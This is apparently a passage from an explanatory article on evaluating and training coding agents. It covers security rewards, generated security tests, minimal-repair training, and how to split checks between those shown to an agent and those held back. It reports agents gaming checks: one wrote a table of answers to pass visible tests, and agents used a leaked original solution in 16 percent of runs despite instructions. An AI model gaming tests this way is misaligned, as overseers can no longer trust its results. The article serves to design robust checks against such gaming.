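Both benchmarks consist of contest problems, whose descriptions are unusually precise. With the same model, PGS solved 70.2 percent of the issues on SWE-bench, compared with 65.5 percent for a standard agent. The researchers did not report SWE-bench results for a method with example tests, so the extra rounds of repair may explain part of the gain. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which leaves less for feedback to fix. Properties can still reveal faults in mature software, such as the bugs that Naziri and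 colleagues found.

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, so a model can catch its own errors this way. On 100 problems, one model wrote a correct program for 63 percent but judged solutions correctly for 87 percent. However, discarding properties that contradict the visible tests does not remove every false one. The false property from an earlier section, that the recipient's balance always rises by the amount paid, agrees with all three `transfer` tests because none of them covers A paying itself. A person should therefore read the properties before the agent starts working towards them.

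### Training on security

Training can break the tie between two programs that pass the same tests. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, trained Qwen 3.5 35B, a fairly small model, partly by rewarding its attempts at coding tasks. An attempt earned −0.5 if it failed both the functional and the security tests, 0.5 if it passed only the functional tests, and 1 if it passed both. (Attempts without a usable patch earned less.) The training compares each reward *r* with the other attempts at the same task:

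advantage = (*r* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose all eight attempts at a task work, but only four are secure. If the reward counted only working code, all eight would score the same and the model would learn nothing from them. With the security tests included, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so each secure attempt has an advantage of +1 and each insecure one −1. Training then makes the secure attempts more likely.

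Before this stage, the model studied examples of planning for security and writing security tests, as well as secure code. An alternative to the reward stage used hints. A copy of the model that had seen a description of the vulnerability guided a copy that had not. The researchers tested each version on 100 features for existing projects and 420 web applications that the model had to build from scratch, and on SWE-bench Verified for ordinary coding ability:

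| Version | Existing projects: works | Existing projects: works and is secure | New applications: works | New applications: works and is secure | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.3% | 13.3% | 33.7% | 18.5% | 60.9% |
| Examples only | 62.0% | 12.7% | 47.7% | 32.2% | 65.0% |
| Examples, then rewards | 60.7% | 14.0% | 51.0% | 33.9% | 63.4% |
| Examples, then hints | 60.0% | 15.3% | 46.8% | 32.9% | 64.7% |

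The share of programs that were both working and secure rose by about 14 to 15 percentage points for new applications, but by at most two points for existing projects. In a separate test on SUSVIBES, where stronger security instructions had helped with only a few tasks, the version trained with hints did better. It securely solved 15 of 78 tasks involving kinds of weakness absent from its training, up from 6 before training.

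Ordinary coding ability also improved after the security training. However, Wang and colleagues took their examples from stronger models, and imitating those models may account for some of the improvement. Hints also slightly lowered the share of working code compared with examples alone, because the model sometimes produced code that handled security at the expense of the feature.

Such training needs many reliable security tests. *AuraForge* generates them from past vulnerability fixes and has produced 679 tasks in three programming languages. On 2,450 working solutions, the generated tests and the original developers' tests each rejected over 98 percent of the vulnerable ones, but the developers' tests also rejected 16.7 percent of the secure ones, compared with 2.8 percent for the generated tests. Most of the developers' false rejections came from tests that required a detail of the original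 fix. A model trained on the developers' tests would learn that some secure code is wrong.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, on solutions that had passed the generated tests. On SUSVIBES, its share of working solutions rose from 12.9 to 28.0 percent, and its share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 2.1 to 5.9 percent. Much of this improvement is in general skill, since the secure share of the working solutions rose only from about 16 to 21 percent. Training with the developers' tests instead raised the working and secure share to 4.8 percent, but the difference is only two of 186 tasks, and fewer training tasks had such tests.

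### Training against unneeded edits

Zhu and colleagues also trained models to make smaller repairs. Supervised training, in which the model imitates minimal repairs, worked poorly on kinds of bug absent from its training data. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts, worked better on them. The resulting model repaired 78.2 percent of the functions with these bugs, with an average excess of only 0.050, and its general coding ability did not decline.

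This avoids the main danger of automatic pruning, which is deleting code the program needs. But the functions averaged about ten lines, and every correct repair was tiny. Nobody has shown that the same training reduces unneeded edits in multi-file patches, where it is often unclear which edits the task needs. A model trained to change as little as possible might also leave duplicate code in place when a new feature calls for merging it.

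### Which checks to show and which to hold back

All three methods convey only the requirements someone thought to include. The indifference argument still applies to everything else, so an agent given a rule about negative amounts but none about speed can still write `transfer_scan`. An agent also aims to pass any check it can see, as the SpecBench agent did when it wrote a table of answers.

A reviewer can limit this by telling the agent every requirement but not every test case. SWE-Gate's main runs work this way, showing the agent the requirement but hiding its test. Hiding the requirement too would be unfair and uninformative, because an agent can't be expected to guess it.

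The agent should see a check if the easiest way to pass it is to meet the requirement, because the agent then gets useful feedback and has little to gain from a trick. This is usually true of property-based tests and comparisons of all accounts before and after a payment. If the agent could pass more easily by handling only the chosen inputs, the reviewer should withhold those inputs. This applies to individual examples, particular attacks and the data for a speed measurement.

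For `transfer`, the division could be:

| What to tell the agent | Check to show | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer changes the total amount of money | Property-based test with three accounts and whole amounts | The same property with fractions and a new random seed |
| A payment changes no account except the sender's and the recipient's | Comparison of every account, with whole balances | An account C that holds 20.40 |
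| Only the owner can move money out of an account | Bob's attempt to take 30 from A | The same attempt through the bank's payment page |
| The time for a payment does not grow with the number of accounts | Timings with 1,000 to 8,000 accounts | A timing with ten million accounts |
| `transfer` looks up accounts with `find_account` | Search for other account lookups | Nothing, but a person reads the patch |

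Suppose the agent submits `transfer_rounding` with a check on the caller and a direct lookup of the two accounts. It passes the original tests and the visible checks of the balances, because they contain no fractions. It fails the hidden case because C's balance drops from 20.40 to 20.

If the reviewer sends back only those two numbers, the agent may round to two decimal places instead. The hidden case then passes, but an account that holds 20.405 because of accrued interest still changes. It is better to tell the agent that a payment changed an account it did not involve. The reviewer should also add fractional balances to the visible comparison and choose a new hidden case, such as 20.405.

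A hidden check loses its value if the agent can submit patches to it repeatedly, even if it reports only a pass or a failure. If each wrong patch has a 10 percent chance of passing, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A team should therefore run hidden checks rarely and replace the cases after revealing them.

The agent must also be unable to find or change the hidden checks. *AuraForge* waits until the agent has finished, then adds its security tests in a fresh copy of the environment and discards the agent's edits to any file the tests use. It also removes the project's history, because agents on SUSVIBES found and used the original solution in 16 percent of 5,174 runs, despite being told not to. A developer without time for all this can at least rerun the property-based tests with a new seed on a clean copy, using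 test files the agent could not edit.
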